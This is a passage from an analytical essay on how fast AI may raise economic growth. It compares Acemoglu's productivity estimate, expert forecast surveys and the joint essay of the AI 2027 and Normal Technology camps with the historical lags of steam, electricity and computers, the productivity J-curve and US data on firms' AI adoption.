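Acemoglu's initial ten-year estimate amounts to 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year. He then lowers the ten-year figure to about 0.55 percent, because the experiments covered easy tasks with clear measures of success and AI should help less with harder ones. The estimated gain in GDP is larger, at 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest more.

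An effect this small would be almost impossible to detect, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest revision to a year's productivity growth was more than four times as large.

### The same calculation with newer AI

Several of these assumptions are now out of date. The list of affected tasks reflects what people expected of AI in 2023, before agents could work for hours on their own. The 23 percent comes from a study of the cost of automating visual tasks, such as inspecting products, with the computer-vision systems of the time. The 27 percent measures the savings when AI helped people who still did the job themselves, and an agent that finishes the whole job can save more.

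The discount for hard tasks also needs revision. The Riemann hypothesis was a hard problem, but its proof had a clear measure of success because a computer could check it. AI's strength now seems to depend more on whether someone can check the answer than on how hard the question is. Many jobs still lack such a check, including much of management, teaching and care.

The table keeps Acemoglu's formula and labor's 54 percent share of costs, but changes the other inputs. The rows below the first are illustrations.

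| Tasks that firms hand to AI | Labor cost saved on them | Gain in TFP over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 50% | 5.4% | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 50% | 10.8% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 80% | 21.6% | 2.0 points |

In the second row, firms use AI for every task that Acemoglu thought it could affect. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024, estimated 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. That falls between the third and fourth rows. The last row is a rough guide because the theorem is exact only for small changes.

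Acemoglu's inputs are out of date, but updating them does not produce explosive growth. Even if AI took over half of all tasks and saved 80 percent of their labor cost, it would add about two percentage points to annual growth, enough to double America's usual rate. The formula gives much higher growth only if the change happens faster. A gain of 5.4 percent adds half a point a year if it takes a decade, but 1.8 points a year if firms achieve it in three years. The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research, which is central to the case for explosive growth.

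Actual use remains far below most of the figures in the table. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people do 1.4 percent of work with AI. That is nearly a third of the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu expected after ten years, and it took about two years to reach. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that Acemoglu's estimate of adoption is somewhat low, though not yet wildly wrong.

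Newer models have changed Acemoglu's views little. In an interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*), he still expected firms to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term. He said huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work. He doubts that such AI is near because current models miss social cues and fail where human judgment matters most. At a Toronto conference, he also rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

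### What the two views predict

Neither side has published a forecast for every physical measure, so the table's entries for construction, electricity, medicines and death rates are inferences from their arguments.

| Measure | AI changes a great deal, over decades | AI changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Output and productivity | Close to trend in the 2020s, then a gradual rise as firms reorganize | At most about 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year for ten years |
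| Construction | Designs and paperwork get faster first; building sites and permits follow slowly | No visible change |
| Electricity | Data centers use much more, well before the economy produces much more | Data centers use more until disappointed investors cut spending |
| Laboratories and medicines | More papers and drug candidates soon, more approved medicines much later | A small rise in output per researcher |
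| Jobs | Most jobs change, and few disappear quickly | Firms automate about 5% of tasks, without mass layoffs |
| Death rates | Little change at first, with large falls possible later | The existing trend continues |

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability at which radiologists still beat AI. If a job is more than a list of tasks, AI can match workers on every test without replacing them.

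Death rates are a less useful test of the weak-link argument. Conversable Economist suggests that AI might speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. Someone could therefore accept Jones's forecast of modest growth and still expect a dramatic rise in life expectancy.

### What would count against them

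Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough in AI's abilities nor a disappointing model should change how much people believe their view. By that standard, the Riemann proof is not evidence against it. They expect 2027 to look "pretty much like" 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. They call their central claim very weak. Their caution is reasonable, but it gives opponents little to test.

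They consider their view more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, which they say would test their claims about the obstacles outside AI much more severely.

Researchers could fairly test the view that AI will spread slowly by recording the date on which AI passes a threshold in a field, then measuring how long the field's output takes to respond. A response within months, repeated across several regulated or physical industries, would be hard to reconcile with this view, while a response after ten years would support it. The writer Derek Thompson has cited average GDP growth and unemployment below 5 percent in its favor, but these are weaker support because people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s also predicted a fairly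 ordinary 2026.

The weak-link model makes firmer predictions. Sustained growth above 6 percent around 2030 would rule out the version in which automation continues at its historical pace, and growth of 30 percent by 2040 would exceed even the version modeled on computing. Spending offers an earlier clue. When σ is below 1, a task's share of spending falls as the task becomes cheaper. If the price of AI keeps falling while the share of income spent on the same tasks rises, bottlenecks are probably weaker than Jones and Tonetti assume. The comparison has to cover a fixed list of tasks, because total spending on AI could also rise as AI takes over new tasks.

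Acemoglu's estimate is the easiest to refute. Digital Today reports that he is watching AI agents in particular, along with how easy AI apps are to use. Agents that could reliably do whole jobs, not just separate tasks, would undermine the assumption that firms will automate only about 5 percent of tasks.

If economists could trace an extra percentage point of TFP growth a year for five years to AI, the total gain would be about seven times what Acemoglu's formula gives for a decade. If no such rise appeared, that would support Acemoglu against people who expect explosive growth soon. It would do little to support him against Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect the large gains to come later.

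## Forecasts already on record and where they diverge

The predictions compared so far come from individual researchers and small groups, but Karger and colleagues surveyed several hundred people for numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public.

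The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. The researchers tried to recruit famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two took part. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more, but it does not have to be in use.

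| Scenario | Research and office work | Robots and vehicles | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days | Robots do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people; taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could | 47.4% |
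| Rapid | AI shrinks years of research into months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer | Robots fix plumbing in any home in the world and do the most dexterous factory work | 14.0% |

The AI specialists gave the rapid scenario 16 percent, only slightly more than the economists did. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, which is already untrue of mathematics. Each scenario describes software and robots together, so someone who expects brilliant software but clumsy robots has no good option to choose.

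### What economists expect

The table shows the median economist's forecasts, first taking everything into account and then assuming the rapid scenario. The growth rates are five-year averages. "2030" covers 2025 through 2029, and "2050" covers 2045 through 2049. Labor force participation is the share of civilians aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
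|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 15.0% |

The 2030 growth forecasts are of little use for judging the effect of very capable AI, because they stop almost a year before the date of the scenarios. The 2050 forecasts are more informative, since the economy would by then have had at least 14 years to adapt. Even so, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent, below the American average of about 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973. For the same period and scenario, the median superforecaster expects 4.0 percent and the median AI specialist 5.3 percent. No group's median is close to explosive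 growth, although a quarter of the AI specialists expect 10 percent or more.

AI accounts for only part of the forecast fall in labor force participation. In the slow scenario, the rate still drops to 59.2 percent by 2050, partly because the population is aging. In the rapid scenario, it is another 4.2 points lower, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population.

In their written explanations, economists most often cited the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of power and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent charts of past data may also have pulled the forecasts toward historical rates.

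The economists' overall growth forecast for 2030 is close to the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by probability:

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.5 percent

Even if they raised the probability of the rapid AI scenario to 50 percent and reduced the other two in proportion, this average growth forecast would rise only to 2.8 percent.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

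Experts can forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts and reached the opposite conclusion.

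Two imaginary forecasters can illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Both growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

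The calculation starts with average growth in each scenario, giving more weight to a forecaster who thinks that scenario more likely. This comes to 7.6 percent in the rapid scenario and 2.24 percent otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. The four parts are then:

- **Disagreement about AI.** The two probabilities lie 0.15 either side of their average, so this part is 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.
- **Each forecaster's uncertainty about AI.** If p is a forecaster's probability for the rapid scenario, the average of p × (1 − p) is 0.165, and 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74.
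- **Disagreement about effects.** This is the variance between the forecasters' growth rates within each scenario, averaged over the scenarios: 0.19.
- **Each forecaster's uncertainty about effects.** This is the average of the squared standard deviations: 0.47.

The total is 6.05. The next table gives each part as a share of the total, for the example and for the real economists.

| Source of the spread | Example | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
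|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about AI | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about AI | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about effects | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. In their disagreements about growth in 2030, differing views of AI's effects matter about 50 times as much as differing views of how likely rapid progress is.

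The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about effects. This error is too small to reverse the result. The economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are 0.6 percentage points apart. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, that gap would account for about 4 percent of the total spread.

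A more important limit is that disagreement about AI progress adds little to disagreement about growth when everyone expects AI to have modest effects. The economists' average growth forecast for the rapid scenario differs from their forecasts for the other two by only about one percentage point, compared with more than five in the example. In a group that expected rapid progress to bring 30 percent growth, the same differences over its probability would far outweigh the economists' disagreement about effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about why AI companies and economists disagree, even if Karger and colleagues are right about why economists disagree with one another.

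### What ordinary growth would show

If most economists are right, growth could stay ordinary even after AI surpasses people at most tasks, so ordinary growth would not by itself show that AI is weak. For a rough calculation, suppose their growth forecasts for 2025 through 2029 form bell curves, centered on 3.4 percent in the rapid scenario, with a standard deviation of 1.98 points, and on 2.4 percent otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. These curves overlap so much that ordinary growth would be only weak evidence against the rapid scenario.

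Average growth of 2.5 percent would then be about 0.6 times as likely in the rapid scenario as otherwise, and would lower the probability of that scenario from 14 percent to 9 percent. Average growth of 6 percent would be nearly ten times as likely in the rapid scenario as otherwise, and would raise its probability to about 60 percent.

People who expect explosive growth soon after AI can do nearly all work should revise their views more if growth stays ordinary, but only once AI has reached that level. The survey's "most tasks" may also fall short of what their theory requires, because the tasks left to people could limit growth.

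### The essay by the two camps

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The essay grew out of a workshop that July, where members of both camps spent two days looking for a strongly held disagreement about the near future and did not find one.

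The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. All five expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it approaches that level, and none expects it to reach it before 2029. They agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all. This supports Cunningham, since the two camps largely agree about what such AI would do and disagree about when it could exist.

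Part of the economic dispute is about how to define strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. A system that outperformed everyone at computer-based work might not meet their definition. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Events in 2026 have already tested some of the expectations the two camps share.

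| Shared expectation | Date | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course: FrontierMath is almost at its maximum |
| AI cannot work on its own for long periods | Until strong AGI | Wrong for some tasks, as Kapoor and Narayanan now accept |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Doubtful in mathematics: a person guided the Riemann proof, but one model in Adamczewski and Bloom's trial did solve open problems |
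| People still do most work, and the world looks much as it did in 2025 | Early 2029 | Correct so far: people still do most work without AI |

AI has advanced faster than both camps expected, while the economy has changed about as little as both expected. Neither result clearly favors one camp, because they made the same predictions. The progress in mathematics fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view slightly less well than the other camp's, since they emphasize learning from real-world use, but a computer can check a proof without it.

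The essay's practical examples would be harder tests. None of its five authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* authors think developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, and perhaps within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. All five promise to keep working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

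### A panel that returns every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on Karger and colleagues' survey, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel is a three-year series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people who work on AI in industry and policy, superforecasters, and members of the public. Mogensen and Stockton report that respondents predict what AI will be like in six months, a year, and five years. Some questions concern events outside the laboratory, such as whether companies will say AI has slowed their hiring or whether AI will be able to plan a real-world event.

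Ajeya Cotra considers the panel especially promising because people explain the worldview behind each prediction, and everyone can later see who was right. But the hiring question is a weak measure of AI's effect, since a company can blame AI for a slowdown that has other causes.

In February 2026, the panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the original survey. Yet its economists expected slightly lower growth by 2030 in that scenario, 3.0 percent instead of 3.3. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it fits the finding that economists' views on AI have little influence on their growth forecasts. The panel's computer scientists expected 5.0 percent.

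In the original survey, Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of growth in GDP and in output per hour from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. Official estimates should arrive in early 2027. One question about the physical world was whether experts will agree at the end of 2030 that people can buy a household robot that does at least four of five chores, including laundry and basic cooking, as well as a typical person and with at least 99 percent reliability.

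### Where the views part

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. It attributes the range to a few assumptions that people can already test. Much of the disagreement described so far is about the length of lags, physical bottlenecks, the speed of science and the demand for human work.

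Economists expect long lags in adoption even when AI is very capable. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that people will use generative AI in only about a quarter of working hours at the start of 2030. The AI Futures Project expects much faster adoption.

Karger and colleagues list physical bottlenecks among economists' reasons for doubting explosive growth, since power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Cotra expects AI to overcome these delays quickly, so shorter construction times would support that view earlier than a rise in GDP would.

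Economists agree that faster research is the main way AI could raise growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an aging population and political trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data could hold research back even if AI did all of it. Progress in mathematics cannot settle whether it would, because proofs require no experiments.

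The forecasts differ most on the demand for human work. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, with 57 percent of the labor force in care and service jobs, up from 46 percent in 2025. Since robots in that scenario are better than most people at household chores, the economists seem to assume that customers will still want human workers. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, most Americans are out of paid work before 2040. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist sees a 10 percent chance that labor force participation will be below 45.5 percent in 2050.

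## How long steam, electricity and computers took to show up in the statistics

Economists who expect AI to affect growth slowly often point to earlier technologies. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added little to British productivity growth until the middle of the 19th century. Electricity took about 40 years to speed up American productivity growth. Computers took 44 years from the first commercial machines, or 24 from the microprocessor.

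The table shows when each statistic visibly moved, with the lag in years in parentheses. Much of the evidence compares whole decades, so the dates are approximate.

| Milestone | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computers (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | 1769 | 1882 | 1951, or 1971 for the microprocessor |
| Heavy investment | 1830s and 1840s (60–80) | 1910s (about 30) | 1980s (about 30, or 10) |
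| Share of power or equipment | 1830: steam equals water power (61) | 1919: motors drive half of factory machinery (37) | Early 1990s: computing equipment earns 5% of business income (about 40, or 20) |
| Productivity of industries that use it | About 1850 (80) | 1920s (about 40) | 1995 (44, or 24) |
| National productivity | About 1850 (80) | 1920s (about 40) | 1995 (44, or 24) |
| Wages | 1830s (60–70) | About 1920 (38) | Late 1990s (about 45, or 25) |

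### Steam

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from Watt's patent and finds a lag of about 80 years. The lag would be slightly shorter if counted from 1776, when Watt's engines went into commercial use, and nearly 140 years if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen's cruder engines began pumping water out of mines.

In 1830 steam and water each supplied about 160,000 horsepower in Britain, and steam engines made up only 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Water power was still cheaper for many users because early steam engines burned so much coal. High-pressure engines needed only 40 percent as much coal as Watt's engines for the same power, but textile mills could not run them economically until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

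Crafts splits the contribution of steam engines to growth into two parts. The first is the falling cost of steam power, which frees resources for other uses. In 1870 a horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year, in 1900 prices. By 1910 it cost £4.0, and Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower, so the yearly saving was

(7.9 − 4.0) × 9.659 million = £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP

Over 40 years, that added about 0.05 percent a year to growth. Giving each worker more steam power added a further 0.09 percent (0.022 × 3.9), because horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year and income from steam engines was 2.2 percent of national income. Railways, which also ran on steam, added another 0.07 percent. The total for 1870–1910 is 0.21 percent a year.

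Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850, and 0.38 points from 1850 to 1870. The table dates the national effect to 1850 because the contribution was highest just afterward. These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as factories moving closer together, but Crafts thinks those also came mostly after 1850.

Railways had a much shorter lag. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital was worth 30 percent of GDP. Railways accounted for most of steam's contribution to growth between 1830 and 1850. If railways are treated as a new technology rather than a late use of steam, they affected national productivity within about 20 years.

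Crafts's figures also show that the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. From 1780 to 1831, British output grew by about 1.7 percent a year and TFP by 0.3 percent. Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which was important because growth continued. A test for unusually fast growth would not have detected it in any of its early decades.

### Electricity

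Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used an electric motor the following year, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The economist Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* made the slow spread of these motors famous. By about 1900, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!. Their share passed half in 1919 and reached almost 80 percent in 1929.

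The delay had much to do with factory design. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceilings, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, which turned all day even when few machines were running. A breakdown could stop the whole plant. Early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

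The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed shafts, so owners could put up light, single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them. One department could stop for changes while the others kept working. But this required a new plant. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners could not profitably scrap old plants that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, following heavy investment in large power stations, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new factories.

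Productivity then rose abruptly. In Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 28 percent in the 20 years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had halved since 1879, but it rose by half in the 1920s. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, though electricity was not the only candidate. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing, 14 percent in farming and 22 percent across the private economy.

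Wages are harder to interpret. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute this mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, caused first by the war and then by new laws. They think high wages and electric factories reinforced each other, since employers who paid more had reason to keep experienced workers and use them well. A rise in wages after a new technology arrives is therefore weak evidence about the technology unless researchers can rule out other changes in the labor market.

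### Computers

The US Census Bureau received one of the first commercial computers, a UNIVAC, in 1951. In 1971 Intel began selling the microprocessor, which made small, cheap computers possible. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

Output per hour grew faster after 1995. The economist Chad Syverson puts its growth at nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s. Wages also rose faster in the late 1990s, but unemployment was very low at the time, so computers were again only one possible cause.

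*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) replies that computers had acted quickly by past standards and that economists had expected "too much too soon". The next table compares Crafts's estimates for the three technologies. The electricity figures are for growth in total output and the others for output per worker or per hour, so the comparison is approximate.

| Technology and period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
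|---|---|
| Steam, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Electricity, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computing and communications, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Even before Solow's remark, computing was adding more to growth than steam ever had. Output per hour grew by only 1.36 percent a year from 1974 to 1990, and computing accounted for half of that. Computing's effect was hard to see because the rest of the economy contributed so little. Part of its lead over steam comes from better statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing before 1995 would still be well ahead of steam but only about level with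 electricity.

How long computing took to show up in the statistics therefore depends on the method. Looking for faster national growth dates the effect to 1995, while estimating computing's own contribution dates it to the 1970s or 1980s. The same problem could arise with AI, because weak growth in the rest of the economy could hide an early contribution from AI, and a recovery there could be mistaken for one.

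### How fast technologies reach other countries

The lags so far measure how long technologies took to affect the statistics in leading countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) instead estimated how long 15 technologies took to come into use in 166 countries. The average was 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred each arrival date from the shape of the usage curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. The curves for steam and motor ships imply that they arrived in the US in 1813, 25 years after the first US steamboat patent, and in Japan in 1901. Delays vary widely. In the 2008 version of the paper, the average is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the data, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

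Newer technologies arrive sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before the digital era. Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) later extended the data to 31 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 119 for steam and motor ships to 2 for 4G mobile networks. It reports a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000, but the only two in the data from after 2000, 3G and 4G, had average lags of 7 and 2 years.

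Extending this trend to AI gives different results depending on the equation. In the WIPO data, personal computers date from 1973 and have an average lag of 14 years. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years a decade, a technology invented in 2022 would have a lag of minus seven years, which is impossible. Comin and Hobijn say that the trend cannot continue forever. Fink and colleagues use a percentage decline, which avoids negative lags. Their equation for all technologies gives a lag of about 8 years for an invention from 2022, but their equation for inventions since 1990 gives about a year and a half.

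That second equation is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G, for which the researchers counted everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they used it. Physical equipment has spread much more slowly. The general equation predicts a lag of about 18 years for solar power and 14 for electric cars, but the actual averages are 56 and 37. Robots may spread more like electric cars than like a network upgrade. Lags for recent inventions also look shorter than they will turn out to be, because the data don't yet include the slowest countries, which haven't adopted them.

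The adoption lag for chatbots was close to zero. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70 percent of worldwide traffic to generative AI at launch but only about 25 percent a month later. The main uncertainty is how long AI will take to affect output after people start using it, and we can infer little about that from the trend toward faster adoption.

### The productivity J-curve

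Measurement may add to the delay. Syverson explains that firms must train workers and redesign their operations before a general-purpose technology pays off. This work creates lasting value, as constructing an office building does, but standard accounts treat it only as a cost. Measured productivity therefore falls at first. Later it rises too much, because the redesigned operations help to produce goods but nobody counts them as an input. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, an idea Syverson developed with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock.

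Suppose a firm uses 100 hours of work a year to make 100 units of goods. It moves 10 hours from production to redesign in the first year and 5 hours in the second. Each hour of redesign creates an asset that is worth one unit and adds 0.2 units of output in every later year.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of redesign work | Measured productivity | Productivity with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
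| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 97 | 5 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |

In the first year, the full calculation is (90 + 10) ÷ 100, so productivity has not fallen. In the third year it is 103 ÷ (100 + 3), because the asset now provides 3 units' worth of input. The firm does make more goods per hour by then, but a statistician who overlooks the asset will overstate TFP by crediting the extra goods to better methods instead of the earlier investment.

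Syverson and colleagues found that earlier technologies could make productivity look too low for well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10 percent. Slow measured growth therefore doesn't show that AI is having no effect. But people who expect large effects can also use this argument to explain away many years of disappointing data.

The J-curve could not hide explosive growth for long. For true growth of 10 percent to be measured as 2 percent, unmeasured investment would have to rise by about 8 percent of output in the first year (over $2 trillion in the United States) and by a similar amount every year after. Surveys of what firms spend on training and reorganization would detect an increase of that size, and could also show whether a smaller J-curve might plausibly explain flat productivity.

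### A smooth delay or a threshold

A reader commenting on Syverson's article objects that David's history of electricity does not fit a smooth curve. The reader argues that factories gained nothing from electric motors until their old power systems wore out and owners rebuilt the whole plant, so productivity should stay flat up to some threshold and then jump.

Electric motors' share of factory power in the United States rose from less than 5 percent in 1899 to half in 1919, while productivity grew slowly. Productivity surged as the share rose from half to almost 80 percent. Some factories still benefited early. Printers and clothing makers adopted motors because they were clean and ran at a steady speed, and some plants saved power by using one motor for each small group of machines. Even if productivity jumps in each factory when it is rebuilt, the national figures may not jump, because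 owners may rebuild at different times. Cheap power and good conditions for investment probably led many American owners to rebuild in the same decade.

If AI has a similar threshold, early productivity figures and the number of firms using AI are both poor guides to later productivity. Researchers would learn more by counting the firms that have reorganized a whole process around AI and comparing their output with that of firms that have only added AI to existing jobs.

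### Wages in industrial Britain

Wages grew slowly during British industrialization, and several economists have treated this as a warning about AI. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the early 19th century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who accused factory owners of growing rich while workers stayed poor. Carl Benedikt Frey, drawing on Allen's work, writes that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12 percent.

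*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes this account with newer data. The table sets each series to 100 in 1770. The second column adjusts earnings for the cost of living to show what workers could buy. The third adjusts them for the prices of everything Britain produced, which is the right comparison for calculating labor's share of national income.

| Year | Output per worker | Earnings, adjusted for the cost of living | Earnings, adjusted for the price of British output |
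|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

Workers' living standards lagged behind output, especially around 1840. But output per worker rose by only 16 percent in the first 50 years, so there was little extra income to share. Allen estimated that labor's share of national income fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, but Crafts finds that it rose to 60 percent. Profits also took a growing share, mostly at the expense of landowners. Steam cannot explain the slow wage growth of these early decades, since it was still adding almost nothing to productivity.

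A technology can also ruin an occupation long before it clearly affects average national wages. The number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850 as power looms replaced them. Their weekly pay had nearly quadrupled by 1805 but was back at its 1770 level by 1830.

### Where AI stands on the same clock

The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that reported using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

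Under the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029. Firms had expected slightly slower growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. Use is much higher among large firms, with a recent average of 40.7 percent for those with at least 250 workers, by Willison's calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

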